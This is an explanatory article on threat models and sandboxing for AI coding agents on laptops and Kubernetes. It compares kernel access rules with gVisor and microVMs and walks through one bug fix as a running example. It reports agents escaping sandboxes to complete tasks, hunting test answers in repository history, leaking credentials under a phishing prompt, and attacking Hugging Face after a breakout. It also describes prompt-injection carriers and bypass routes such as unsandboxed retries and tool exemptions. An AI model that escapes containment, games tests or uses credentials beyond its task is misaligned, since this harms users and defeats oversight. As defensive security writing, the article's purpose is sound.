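# Threat models for AI agent sandboxes on developer machines and Kubernetes clusters

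## What an agent sandbox has to protect, and from whom

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it run commands, edit files and call other tools. A sandbox is the set of enforced limits on what the agent's processes can reach. Without one, an agent with a command line can do whatever its user account can do, and on a developer's machine that account can reach private files, saved passwords and an employer's servers. Anthropic's May 2026 engineering report, *How we contain Claude across products*, splits the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. Better training has lowered the likelihood, but each new kind of access increases the possible damage, or blast radius, which a sandbox can limit.

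*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) adopts Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The agent program sends the model a list of messages, beginning with standing instructions and the user's request. If the model's text reply contains a tool request, such as a shell command, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the list and sends the list back. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the program reaches its step limit. The program may run all of these commands without a person reading any of them.

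An agent can do harm by five routes, or threat vectors: the files it can open, the network it can reach, the kernel it runs on, the other tenants of the same system, and the credentials it can use. Tenants are the users, customers or agents whose work must be kept separate from the agent's own.

### Processes, kernels and pods

A process is a running program. The kernel is the core of the operating system and directly controls memory, disks and network hardware. To open a file, contact another machine or start a second program, a process must send the kernel a request, known as a system call. Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel" and lists hundreds of them. When an agent's shell command deletes a folder, it makes a series of system calls, and the kernel carries out each one that the user account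 is permitted to make.

A container is a group of processes to which the kernel shows a restricted view of the machine, with their own file tree, process list and network address. These processes still call the kernel of the host, the machine they run on. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and the processes in it call its own kernel. The two arrangements are usually labelled "shared kernel" and "separate kernel", and Willison (2026) draws the same distinction between containers and small virtual machines when recommending a field guide to AI sandboxes. The distinction matters because kernels are very large programs and have flaws. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* gives the example of a kernel that mishandles a malformed network packet, a flaw that affects every container on the host if they share that kernel.

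Kubernetes is open-source software for running containers across many machines. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* defines a cluster as a set of worker machines, called nodes, plus a control plane that manages the whole cluster. The smallest unit Kubernetes runs is a pod, which Kubernetes' *Pods* defines as one or more containers with shared storage and a shared network address. Kubernetes places each pod on a node, where it stays until it finishes, someone deletes it, or the node fails or runs short of resources. A node can run many pods, and their containers all share the node's kernel unless the operator arranges otherwise.

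### One bug fix, on a laptop and in a pod

In a hypothetical case, Ines maintains an invoicing program that crashes on 29 February. She gives the bug report to a coding agent, which finds the fault, installs a newer version of a date library, runs the tests and pushes a branch to the company's Git host for review.

The first time, the agent runs on Ines's laptop, under her user account, with the folder that holds the invoicing code as its workspace. The same disk holds her other projects, the SSH keys she uses to log in to servers, a file of cloud credentials, and her editor and shell settings. The second time, Ines sends the bug report to a hosted coding service, which starts a pod, copies the repository into it and runs the same agent there, without involving her laptop. The pod's node also runs pods for other customers.

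The job has the same legitimate needs in both places:

- **Files:** read and write access to the workspace, read access to the language's tools and libraries, and some scratch space.
- **Programs:** permission to start a shell, Git, the package installer and the test runner, often and in quick succession.
- **Destinations:** the model provider, the package registry (the public server that hands out libraries) and the Git host, with perhaps a documentation site.
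- **Secrets:** the right to call the model, and the right to push one branch to one repository.

These needs change during the job. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) points out that an install step legitimately needs the network and write access to the folder of installed packages, while the test step that follows should have neither. The install step also brings in third-party code that neither the model nor Ines has read. A package can run scripts while it installs, and the tests then execute the library itself, in both cases with the same access as the agent's processes. This exposure remains even if the model follows its instructions perfectly.

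The agent can do its job without access to the developer's other projects, the SSH keys for unrelated servers, the machines on the office network, other customers' pods or the cluster's control plane, so a sandbox can block all of these. It has to leave the access that the job needs, so an agent allowed to push a branch can still push a bad one.

### Who might turn the agent against its user

A threat model is a written account of what a system has to protect and from what. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the web standards body's security group that W3C has not endorsed, has useful definitions for most of its parts. An asset is something of value to anyone with a stake in the system. A trust boundary is a place where different authorities or levels of privilege meet. An assumption is a condition that people believe to be true and that the model depends on. The remaining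 part is the attacker, though the word is a little narrow because threats can also be accidental. OWASP's *Threat Modeling Project*, from a community that publishes guidance on software security, counts incidental events such as a failed storage device as threats, and an agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake is a threat of that kind.

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) gives a threat model for a sandbox on macOS. The attacker controls the model, the program around it and all the code the agent writes or runs, and may have put hostile files in the workspace before the session began. The assets to protect include files outside the workspace, sensitive files inside it, and the authority to act under another agent's name or on someone's approval. Commey trusts the kernel, the operator who writes the rules and the reviewer who answers approval requests. The threat model excludes escapes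 through the kernel and leaks in which the agent encodes a secret it was allowed to read into traffic to a permitted address.

Wang and Zheng also trust the host's kernel, as does *Aegis OS* (2026), a design for running several agents on behalf of several organisations. Trusting the kernel is a reasonable way to limit the scope of research, but it means that good results in these three papers are evidence about files, network and credentials, not about the kernel. W3C recommends asking, for every assumption, what threat appears if it is false. A kernel flaw on the laptop exposes everything Ines has on the machine, while the same flaw on the node exposes every customer with a pod there.

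Anthropic names three sources of harm. The first is user misuse, which can be careless or malicious. Ines might tell the agent to get round a check that annoys her, or to run a destructive command she doesn't understand. The second is model misbehaviour, where the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. For example, if the Git host rejects a push, the agent might look for another key that works. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. It doesn't expect this risk to shrink steadily as models improve, because more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

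Outside attackers are the remaining source. Some attack the software around the model in conventional ways. Others use prompt injection, planting instructions in content the agent reads so that the agent follows them. This is possible because the loop described earlier puts tool output in the same list of messages as the user's request. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular general-purpose agents and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted text this way. For Ines, the planted text could be in the bug report, a file in the repository, a commit message or a web page, all of which *Aegis OS* lists as carriers.

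Models do resist attacks. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The rate after 100 attempts is more relevant to a project that takes bug reports from the public, because an attacker can keep trying.

In practice the three sources overlap. In February 2026, during an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher phished an employee into starting Claude Code, the company's coding agent for developers' own machines, with a prompt that read like routine instructions. One of the set-up steps asked the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. An attacker wrote the prompt, a user entered it and the model carried it out, so it is hard to attribute the incident to one source,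 and harder still to see how a sandbox could have done so at the time.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on a sandbox for Mac computers, treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox. Prasakis calls it immaterial whether an attacker injected instructions or the model hallucinated something dangerous unprompted. This approach is practical because a limit that holds against a hostile agent also holds against a confused one.

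A threat model can also start from the setting in which the agent runs. Anthropic reports that each of its agent products needs a different containment design because each serves a different audience. Its chat service, claude.ai, runs code on Anthropic's servers, so the company has to protect its infrastructure and keep tenants away from one another. With Claude Code, the user's machine needs protection.

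Prasakis's rule seems right about what to expect of the agent, but the risk of each assumption also depends on who is using the sandbox. Ines has no reason to break into her own laptop. A customer of the hosted service may want to break into the node to steal other companies' source code, and he doesn't need prompt injection, because he can submit hostile code as his own project as often as he likes. Trusting a shared kernel is therefore riskier in the pod than on the laptop. That difference may be smaller now that people aren't the only ones looking for flaws. Prasakis cites the case in which OpenAI's agents found and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, got out of their sandbox to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent that can do that is a serious attacker even on a laptop whose owner means no harm.

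### Towards the host and towards the network

Whoever the attacker is, the harm has to leave the sandbox through one of two boundaries, which Prasakis calls south and north. The south boundary faces the host. It protects the machine from an agent that would install malware or delete or alter files, and threats cross it only outwards. The north boundary faces the network, meaning every machine other than the host. It protects the data inside the sandbox from theft, and it protects other people from the agent, as Hugging Face needed protecting. Threats cross this boundary in both directions, because hostile content can also enter through the network.

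Closing one boundary does little to secure the other. An agent confined to the workspace on Ines's laptop can still send the invoicing code to a stranger if it can contact any address, and an agent with no network access can still wipe her home folder if it can write anywhere on the disk. An agent's code can also cross into the host after the agent has stopped. Commey notes that an agent's files remain after its session ends, and that other tools, such as an editor or Git, may later run what it wrote outside the sandbox.

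In the pod the host is the node, and the network side includes neighbouring pods and the cluster's control plane as well as the internet. Other tenants therefore lie across both boundaries at once: an agent might reach them through the kernel they share with it or through the network between them. Credentials straddle the boundaries too. The agent usually finds a key in a file or in a process's settings and then uses it over the network, against a server that sees nothing unusual in a valid key. This is why five vectors describe the exposure better than two boundaries do. For the two versions of Ines's bug fix, the assets are these:

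| Threat vector | At stake on the laptop | At stake in the pod |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The invoicing code; Ines's other projects and documents; editor, shell and Git settings that other programs act on later | The copy of the invoicing code; any storage shared with other containers; the node's own files |
| Network | Private code and data that could leave the machine; devices on the home or office network; outside parties the agent might attack | Private code and data that could leave the pod; the service's internal systems and the cluster's control plane; outside parties the agent might attack |
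| Kernel | The whole laptop, with every file and process on it | The node and every pod running on it |
| Other tenants | Usually no other customers, but other agents' workspaces and any other person's account on the machine | Other customers' code, secrets and running jobs, and their share of the node's capacity |
| Credentials | SSH keys, cloud credentials, saved logins, the key for the model provider, Ines's rights on the Git host | The token for pushing the branch, the key for the model provider, any identity the cluster or cloud gives the pod |

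## The case for access rules on a shared kernel

The simplest way to confine Ines's agent is to keep it on its current kernel and have the kernel block any access the bug fix doesn't need. Anthropic does this in Claude Code, and OpenAI does it in its coding agent, Codex. Supporters argue that an agent does most of its harm through access it legitimately has, so the rules about files and network addresses matter more than the choice of kernel. They also say that enforcing these rules adds very little overhead.

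### How the kernel checks one command

Suppose the agent has edited the date code and the model outputs a request to run the tests. The agent program, which has all of Ines's access, reads the request and starts the test runner under limits that don't apply to the agent program itself.

On a Mac, the limits come from Seatbelt, Apple's framework for restricting what a process may do. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex writes a list of rules in memory and passes it to `sandbox-exec`, the macOS program that starts a process under such a list. In simplified form, the list denies everything except reading any file and writing inside the workspace. When the test runner tries to open a file for writing, the kernel checks the operation and path against the list. If a test tries to change Ines's shell settings, the request fails regardless of who wanted the change.

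Linux divides the same work among several kernel features. Bubblewrap, an open-source launcher, builds namespaces, each of which gives a group of processes its own view of one kind of resource. In the mount namespace, it mounts the disk as read-only, then mounts the workspace again as writable. A process namespace hides Ines's other programs from the tests. A network namespace cuts the tests off from the network unless the launcher provides a route, as Claude Code does by relaying traffic to a proxy outside the sandbox.

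Landlock restricts file access without changing a process's view of the filesystem. The process gives the kernel a list of the paths it still needs, and the kernel then denies access to the rest. Newer kernels can also restrict TCP ports, signals and some of the channels between local programs. Willison (2025) found in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* that Codex used Landlock to restrict file access, but Codex now uses bubblewrap for this by default.

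Seccomp filters system calls by checking each call's number and plain numeric arguments before the kernel acts on it. The filter can't follow an argument that points to memory, such as a file path, so it suits broad refusals, while the other features handle rules about paths. According to *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex first has bubblewrap build the restricted view. A helper inside that view then installs the seccomp filter and sets the no-new-privileges flag, which stops a process from gaining extra rights by starting a more powerful program.

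With all of these features, the launcher sets the rules before the test runner starts, and every child process inherits them. A process can add Landlock rules or seccomp filters to itself, but it can't remove the ones it started with. Inheritance matters because a test runner starts many other programs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that an agent program can inspect a command before it runs but can't monitor what happens once a subprocess takes over. For example, a ban on the download tool `curl` doesn't stop a test script from contacting the same server by other means, but the script's system calls still go through the kernel, where the inherited rules apply.

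### What Claude Code and Codex allow by default

Claude Code and Codex use much the same primitives, but they would give Ines quite different protection by default. Anthropic ships Claude Code with the sandbox off, so Ines would have to turn it on with `/sandbox`. Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode, as OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains. The table describes Claude Code with its sandbox on and draws on both companies' documentation, including OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

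| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On at installation | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | The workspace, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The workspace and temporary folders, except the workspace's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders |
| What commands can read | Nearly the whole disk | Nearly the whole disk |
| Network access for commands | No domain until the user, a rule or a classifier approves it | Off until the user allows it |
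| Seccomp filter on Linux | An optional extra, which blocks local sockets | Included |
| Windows without its Linux subsystem | Commands run without a sandbox | A separate Windows sandbox |

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Its tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. Local tool servers and hooks (commands the user attaches to events such as the start of a session) run with the user's full access. Codex's limits cover both its own file operations and the commands it starts. Codex recommends read-only mode for folders without version control, where a bad edit would be harder to undo.

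Both products restrict reading much less than writing. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that commands can read SSH keys and cloud credentials unless the user denies access to those folders. Yet Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which announced the feature, claims that a compromised Claude Code can't steal a user's SSH keys. Because the agent can read the keys by default, that claim depends entirely on the network limit. Codex users can deny reads too. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles, still in beta, that can make every file of secrets in a workspace unreadable while leaving the rest writable.

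The companies' settings for their own staff are a useful guide to how much they trust the defaults. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes an internal configuration that permits only the read-only and workspace-writing modes, so employees can't switch to full access. The network policy lets Codex reach expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### The same limits in a pod

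When Ines sends the bug to the hosted service, the agent runs in a container, where its local sandbox may not start. Bubblewrap has to create namespaces, and many containers block this. In that case, OpenAI advises configuring the container to provide the isolation and running Codex inside it with Codex's own sandbox turned off. Anthropic offers a weaker sandbox mode that works in containers, but advises using it only where something else already provides isolation. The pod's settings can therefore be the agent's only limits.

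Kubernetes pods rely on the same kernel features. When Kubernetes assigns a pod to a node, a program on the node called the container runtime creates the namespaces and places the pod's processes in a control group, a kernel feature that counts and can cap the memory and processor time they use. The runtime then starts the agent. These limits apply to the agent program and its commands for as long as the container lasts, and no program in the pod decides for each command whether to apply them.

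Many of the stricter limits are off by default. Linux divides the administrator's power into capabilities, such as the right to change a file's owner. A container usually starts with a modest set of capabilities and keeps them unless the pod's specification drops them. Kubernetes also runs containers without a seccomp filter unless the pod's specification sets one or the cluster's administrator has changed the default.

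Kubernetes publishes three Pod Security Standards so that operators don't have to choose every setting themselves. Privileged permits everything. Baseline blocks well-known ways of gaining access to the node, such as mounting its folders or joining its network namespace, but accepts a pod that requests no seccomp filter. Restricted requires a seccomp filter, a non-root user and no-new-privileges, and it makes the pod drop every capability except the one for listening on low-numbered network ports. Operators apply a standard by labelling a section of the cluster. A default Kubernetes installation enforces none of the standards on sections without a label.

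| Local primitive | Pod setting | State by default |
|---|---|---|
| Mount namespace | The container's own file tree | On |
| Read-only disk with a writable workspace | Read-only root file system, with a writable volume for the workspace | **Off** |
| Process namespace | The container's own process list | On |
| Network namespace | The pod's own network address | On |
| No route out except through a proxy | Network policy, if the cluster's network software supports it | **Off** |
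| User namespace, which maps the sandbox's users to less powerful ones outside | `hostUsers: false` | **Off** |
| Landlock path rules | No pod setting; an AppArmor or SELinux profile is the nearest equivalent | Depends on the node |
| Seccomp filter | `seccompProfile: RuntimeDefault` | **Off** |
| No-new-privileges flag | `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` | **Off** |
| The developer's ordinary user account | Run as non-root and drop all capabilities | **Off** |
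| Process and memory caps in tools such as Sandlock | Control-group limits | **Off** |

The Restricted standard requires settings for seccomp, no-new-privileges, the user account and capabilities, but not a read-only file system, a memory cap or a network policy. A pod can therefore meet the strictest standard and still let Ines's agent send the invoicing code to any address on the internet.

### Why permitted access comes first

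Even with a flawless kernel of its own, the agent needs access to the repository, the right to push a branch and a connection to the Git host. An attacker who has planted instructions in the bug report can try to use all three against Ines. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, separates the agent's kernel from the host's, but it doesn't decide which mounted folders the agent should read or which servers it should contact. Somebody has to write those rules whichever kernel the agent uses, and a separate kernel adds protection only against attacks on the host's kernel.

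An incident with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, fits this argument closely. Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine, and its allowlist included Anthropic's own servers because the product can't work without them. Anthropic learned from an outside report that a malicious file in the workspace could lead the agent to upload other files to the attacker's account on those servers, not the user's account. The data left even though the virtual machine worked as intended. In the phishing exercise described earlier, the credentials also left by a permitted path, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing traffic could have stopped them.

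Anthropic has reported too few incidents to show how often each kind of failure happens. It says its hypervisors, seccomp filters and gVisor, a kernel that runs as an ordinary program, have all been dependable, while the proxy it built itself failed. That is a good reason to put effort into access rules first, but not to do without a hypervisor.

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems in order to find their weaknesses, puts the controls in a similar order. It treats three as mandatory:

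- limits on outgoing network traffic
- a block on writing files outside the workspace
- a block on writing to configuration files anywhere, including inside the workspace

NVIDIA lists virtualization only as a recommended control, along with limits on reading and keeping secrets away from the agent. It bases this ranking on its team's experience and doesn't publish counts of attacks. The mandatory controls address one threat, prompt injection through content the agent reads. The ranking might well change if the main threat were instead a customer who rents a pod to attack the node.

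#### Prompts that people stop reading

Access rules also reduce the need for people to approve commands. Claude Code originally asked before each write, shell command and network connection. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew, a problem known as approval fatigue. A careful user would also approve most prompts, since most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so the 93% doesn't prove carelessness. But a prompt approved out of habit provides no protection, and the user may still believe that it does.

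An agent in a sandbox can run ordinary commands without asking, because the kernel limits the damage. Anthropic's launch post reports that this cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, so 100 prompts would become 16. Other developers' projects may need more exceptions. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented. Fewer prompts improve safety indirectly, because Ines is more likely to read 16 than 100, and most of those that remain concern something outside the sandbox.

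In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Unlike a kernel rule, which applies whether or not anyone is watching, this supervision depends on someone noticing that the agent has gone off course. That becomes harder as the agent's commands get longer and as users run several agents at once.

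#### What the rules cost

Sandlock is a Linux sandbox designed for agents that run many short commands on a developer's machine. Wang and Zheng divide its rules by when each decision can be made. The writable folders, permitted ports and forbidden system calls are settled before a command starts, so Sandlock passes them to Landlock and seccomp, and the kernel enforces them by itself. Other decisions depend on what the program does as it runs, such as which server it contacts or which program it starts next. For these, seccomp pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor, a process outside the sandbox.

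If the tests try to contact a server, the supervisor copies the address from the program's memory, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. The program can't substitute a different address after the check because nothing reads the original again. When the supervisor can't make a decision safely, it refuses the request. The same mechanism lets an agent program withdraw network access as soon as the install step ends and the tests begin. Sandlock can also keep a command's file changes separate until the user accepts or discards them.

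In Wang and Zheng's tests on an ordinary workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a small command, and the whole run was about 44 times faster than under Docker, a widely used container tool. The database Redis handled 75,200 write requests a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. In Docker, Redis ran at about 76% of its normal rate. Sending a connection through the supervisor increases the round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds, but that is very little compared with a call to a model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

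The Docker comparison slightly favors Sandlock because it includes the start-up time of a new container for every command. A service that keeps one container open for the whole bug fix has that delay only once. Wang and Zheng also list typical start-up times of about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, and 200 for gVisor, but their reported benchmarks include neither. The benchmarks therefore show that access rules add little overhead, but not how much a separate kernel would slow down a real coding session.

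The developers' evidence on security is thinner. Sandlock passed all ten of their checks, including attempts to read a file outside the permitted folders and to connect to a server outside the allowlist. The checks confirm that the rules work as written, but they don't test them against a determined attack. Sandlock also limits memory and process numbers through its supervisor. The developers acknowledge that these limits can stop a buggy program from using too much, but that control groups are stronger against a program that is trying to exhaust the machine.

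### What the sandbox leaves to trust

One weakness that supporters of access rules concede is that the agent program is not restricted by the rules itself and controls whether they apply to each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt, or a tired user's click, can cause the program to run a command without a sandbox.

In Claude Code the exception is a documented feature. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. The user must approve the retry in manual mode, but in the mode that bypasses permissions it runs without a prompt. A standing permission can also remove the prompt. If Ines has approved all `curl` commands to save time, that approval includes `curl` commands that run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA considers this kind of arrangement inadequate and wants fresh approval every time an action would break the isolation rules.

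Users can also exempt particular tools. Ines might exempt `docker compose`, which starts containers according to instructions in a file. If that file is in the workspace, the agent can edit it and then run `docker compose` with Ines's full access. The exemption therefore covers both the program and whatever the agent writes for it to run.

Some users let a second model decide whether to approve a request. Codex can send requests to cross the sandbox boundary to a reviewing agent, which denies the most dangerous ones and blocks the action if the review fails. Claude Code's automatic mode uses a classifier, and Anthropic found that it missed about 17% of the actions in which the agent overstepped its task. Automated review avoids human fatigue, but each mistake can let a command run without the kernel's limits.

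A stricter configuration closes most of this gap. Claude Code has one setting that turns off the unsandboxed retry and another that stops the program from starting when the sandbox isn't available. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* describes a more thorough option, which is to run all of Claude Code, including its file tools, tool servers and hooks, inside the Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits. The agent program can't exempt a command from these outer limits because they apply to the agent program too. An ordinary pod already confines the agent program in this way.

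The other weakness, which no setting removes, is that Seatbelt, Landlock, seccomp and namespaces all depend on the kernel working correctly. A single serious kernel flaw can defeat all of them at once. A seccomp filter helps by putting some of the kernel's code out of reach, but it must still allow the many system calls that compilers, package installers and test runners need. Bubblewrap can increase the exposure because it usually needs user namespaces, which let ordinary users reach kernel code that has often contained flaws. Recent versions of Ubuntu restrict user namespaces for this reason. Anthropic's instructions are the better ones to copy because they lift the restriction only for bubblewrap, while the command in OpenAI's guide lifts it for every program on the machine.

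NVIDIA lists kernel flaws among the risks that remain after its mandatory controls. It adds that virtualization often adds little delay compared with the wait for the model, which weakens the speed argument for a shared kernel. On Ines's laptop, the access rules still provide most of the protection. The hosted service may have hostile tenants, and for those Wang and Zheng themselves recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine built to start quickly.

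## The case for a separate kernel

Giving the agent's code its own kernel is one way to address flaws in a shared kernel. gVisor's kernel is an ordinary program that imitates Linux, while a microVM runs a second copy of Linux inside a small virtual machine. Supporters of these designs accept that sandboxes still need rules for files and network addresses, but they object to letting unreviewed code call the kernel that runs the whole machine.

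### A kernel written as a program

gVisor's central part is the Sentry, a process that acts as the kernel for everything in the sandbox. When Ines's test runner makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and the Sentry handles it. In an example from gVisor's developers, a program requests its own process ID. The Sentry keeps its own list of the sandbox's processes, so it can look up the ID without making a system call to the host.

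No system call passes straight through to the host, so the developers have had to rewrite much of Linux, including memory management, file systems and a network stack. They used Go, a language that prevents most of the memory errors behind kernel exploits. If the Sentry lacks a Linux feature, programs in the sandbox can't use it.

The Sentry still needs the host kernel for some jobs, such as pausing a process until data arrives. It runs under its own namespaces and a seccomp filter that, in the usual configuration, stops it from starting programs or opening network connections on the host. An ordinary container relies on the same primitives, but its filter has to allow the system calls that Ines's tests might need, while the Sentry's filter has to allow only those the Sentry itself makes.

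A separate process, the Gofer, controls access to files. When the sandbox starts, the Gofer gives the Sentry a file descriptor (a handle to something already open) for each folder tree that the sandbox may use. The Sentry can open files only inside those trees. Until 2023, the Gofer carried out every file operation. *Faster filesystem access with Directfs* (Ranjan, 2023) reports that letting the Sentry open files directly more than doubled the speed of looking up a file's details and cut the running time of more realistic workloads by 12%. But gVisor now depends more on Linux's own file isolation, because the Sentry's filter has to permit calls that open files. gVisor's *Filesystem* explains how to restore the older arrangement, which is slower but stricter.

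### A second Linux in a small virtual machine

In a microVM, the agent's processes call a guest kernel, usually a cut-down Linux. The guest kernel manages memory and processes as it would on a physical machine, and most of its code runs directly on the processor. When the guest needs something from outside the VM, such as data from a disk, the processor transfers control to the hypervisor on the host. A host program called the virtual machine monitor then simulates the disk, network card or other device.

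Firecracker, a monitor Amazon built for its cloud services, keeps these virtual devices to a minimum. Kata Containers, an open-source project, runs containers inside small virtual machines while letting Kubernetes manage them like any other containers. A virtual machine can exchange files with the host through a shared folder. A common method is VirtioFS, where the guest kernel sends file requests to a host program that opens files only in the chosen folder.

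### One file read in three sandboxes

Suppose Ines's tests need to read the file that contains the date code. In an ordinary container, the request goes to the host kernel, which applies the seccomp filter, finds the file in the container's file tree, checks the permissions and copies the data to the test runner. A malicious test has to exploit one flaw in the part of the host kernel that the filter leaves open.

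In gVisor, the same request goes to the Sentry, which finds the file in its own records and opens it through a descriptor from the Gofer. The Sentry then makes its own system call to read the data. The test runner can't choose the details of that call, so an attacker normally has to take control of the Sentry before exploiting the host kernel through the few calls the Sentry is allowed to make. The Sentry and the Linux kernel share no code, so a flaw in one is unlikely to exist in the other.

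In a microVM, the guest kernel handles a program's request to read a file. If it read the file recently, it may still have the data in memory and can return it without contacting the host. Otherwise it sends a request to the shared-folder program or to a virtual disk, and a program on the host reads the real file. An attacker who controls the guest kernel still has to break the hypervisor, a virtual device or the shared-folder program to reach the host.

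| | Ordinary container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that answers the test runner | Host kernel | Sentry | Guest kernel |
| Code that fetches the file from the host | Host kernel | Sentry, through a descriptor from the Gofer | Shared-folder program or virtual disk |
| Code an attacker has to defeat | The part of the host kernel that the filter leaves open | The Sentry, then the host kernel through a short list of calls | The guest kernel, then the hypervisor or a host program that serves the guest |

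The guest kernel may be no obstacle to an agent. In Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for running coding agents in microVMs, the agent has administrator rights inside the virtual machine. Docker's *Isolation layers* treats the hypervisor as the boundary and does not rely on user separation inside the guest.

### Why supporters want the host kernel out of reach

Whoever writes a seccomp filter for an ordinary container has to guess which system calls an attacker will need, and gVisor's developers argue that a filter general enough for most programs exposes most of the kernel. A separate kernel removes the need to guess because all the agent's system calls go to the Sentry or the guest kernel, and the host receives only the narrower set of requests that those make. The protection therefore extends to attacks that nobody has thought of, including any that a more capable model might devise.

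A separate kernel matters more for agents than for most software. In April 2026 Superuser, the OpenInfra Foundation's magazine, reported on a panel of engineers who work on Kata Containers and Kubernetes. Zvonko Kaiser of NVIDIA said that operators know which databases and services an ordinary microservice will contact, but an agent's behaviour can change with what it reads. Xu Wang, who founded Kata, compared model-written code to a stranger's code on a public cloud, which providers isolate because they can't vouch for it.

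The panel disagreed about which workloads need strict sandboxing. Kaiser would sandbox every workload that its operator doesn't fully trust, and he thinks no workload deserves full trust. Janet Kuo, a Kubernetes maintainer at Google, reserves strict sandboxing for agents that run generated code, use a shell or contact the network, and thinks an agent that only summarises text may be fine in an ordinary container. Ines's agent needs strict sandboxing under either rule, but Kuo's seems more useful because an operator can use it to decide where to spend money.

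*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparative security study, also cites some evidence of how skilled the attacker might be. In work by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent completed 22 of the 32 steps in an attack on a corporate network, and performance kept rising as the researchers gave the agents more computing time. Breaking into a network takes different skills from exploiting a kernel, so the result supports the argument for a separate kernel only indirectly.

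#### A different boundary, with flaws of its own

A sandbox without direct access to the host kernel still reaches it indirectly. In each of the file reads above, the host kernel eventually reads the disk. gVisor's *Security Model* acknowledges this for both designs and warns against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a system safer. Some virtual devices run inside the host kernel and can be more complex than a simple system call. The monitor often has no sandbox of its own, so a flaw in it may give an attacker wide access to the host. gVisor's developers stand to benefit from that comparison, but Anthropic, which uses both designs, gives customers the same warning in *Securely deploying AI agents*.

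Neither design offers much protection against side channels, in which code infers another program's secrets from how shared hardware behaves. gVisor relies on the host and the processor for that defence, and on the host's control groups to stop a program from using up the machine's resources.

### Virtual machines on a developer's computer

Docker Sandboxes starts a separate microVM for each agent session on macOS, Windows or Linux. Firecracker runs only on Linux, so Docker wrote its own monitor, which uses the hypervisor built into each operating system. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) gives another reason for choosing virtual machines. Coding agents often need to build and start containers, and doing so inside an ordinary container usually requires extra privileges, which weaken the isolation.

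Docker puts a private copy of its container software, Docker Engine, inside each microVM. This closes the gap that Ines would open by exempting `docker compose` from Claude Code's sandbox. The agent can still edit the file that describes the containers, but they start inside the virtual machine and can't use the Docker Engine on her laptop. By default, however, Docker shares the current folder with full write access, so the agent's changes appear on the laptop immediately. In clone mode, the agent can read the repository, but its edits stay in a private copy until Ines fetches them.

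Prasakis built SideKernel for Macs using Apple's Virtualization framework and a small Linux kernel that the Kata project maintains. A helper program inside the virtual machine mounts the current folder through VirtioFS and communicates with the Mac through a virtual socket, a channel that doesn't use the ordinary network. Prasakis openly accepts the risks of some of SideKernel's conveniences. For instance, when a program in the sandbox starts listening on a network port, SideKernel makes the port available on the Mac without the user's approval. That helps with testing a web page, but a hostile agent could use it to offer the user a malicious service.

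The security case for SideKernel rests on its design. Nobody has formally reviewed its security, and Prasakis has tested it on only two generations of Mac processor. It runs Linux, so developers testing native Mac applications need Seatbelt or a full macOS virtual machine instead.

#### What Anthropic learned from Cowork

Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork because its users do general office work and may not understand shell commands. They can't be expected to judge whether an exception to the sandbox's limits is safe, so those limits can't depend on their judgment. Cowork uses Apple's Virtualization framework on a Mac and Microsoft's equivalent on Windows. The guest has its own Linux kernel and can access only the folder the user selects and a folder of Claude's settings.

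In the first version of Cowork, the agent program ran inside the virtual machine along with the commands it started. No program on the host could let a command run outside the sandbox, as Claude Code's agent program can. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic therefore moved the agent program onto the host and kept code execution in the virtual machine. Claude can now respond when the virtual machine crashes and help the user fix it. Anthropic also moved local tool servers to the host, partly because some have to work with programs there.

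Anthropic says moving the agent program from the virtual machine to the host made little difference to security, since the virtual machine still limits the files and network addresses that code the agent runs can reach. That holds for a malicious test or install script. It is less convincing for the agent program itself, which now handles untrusted text on the host, where the virtual machine would not limit the damage from a flaw in the program.

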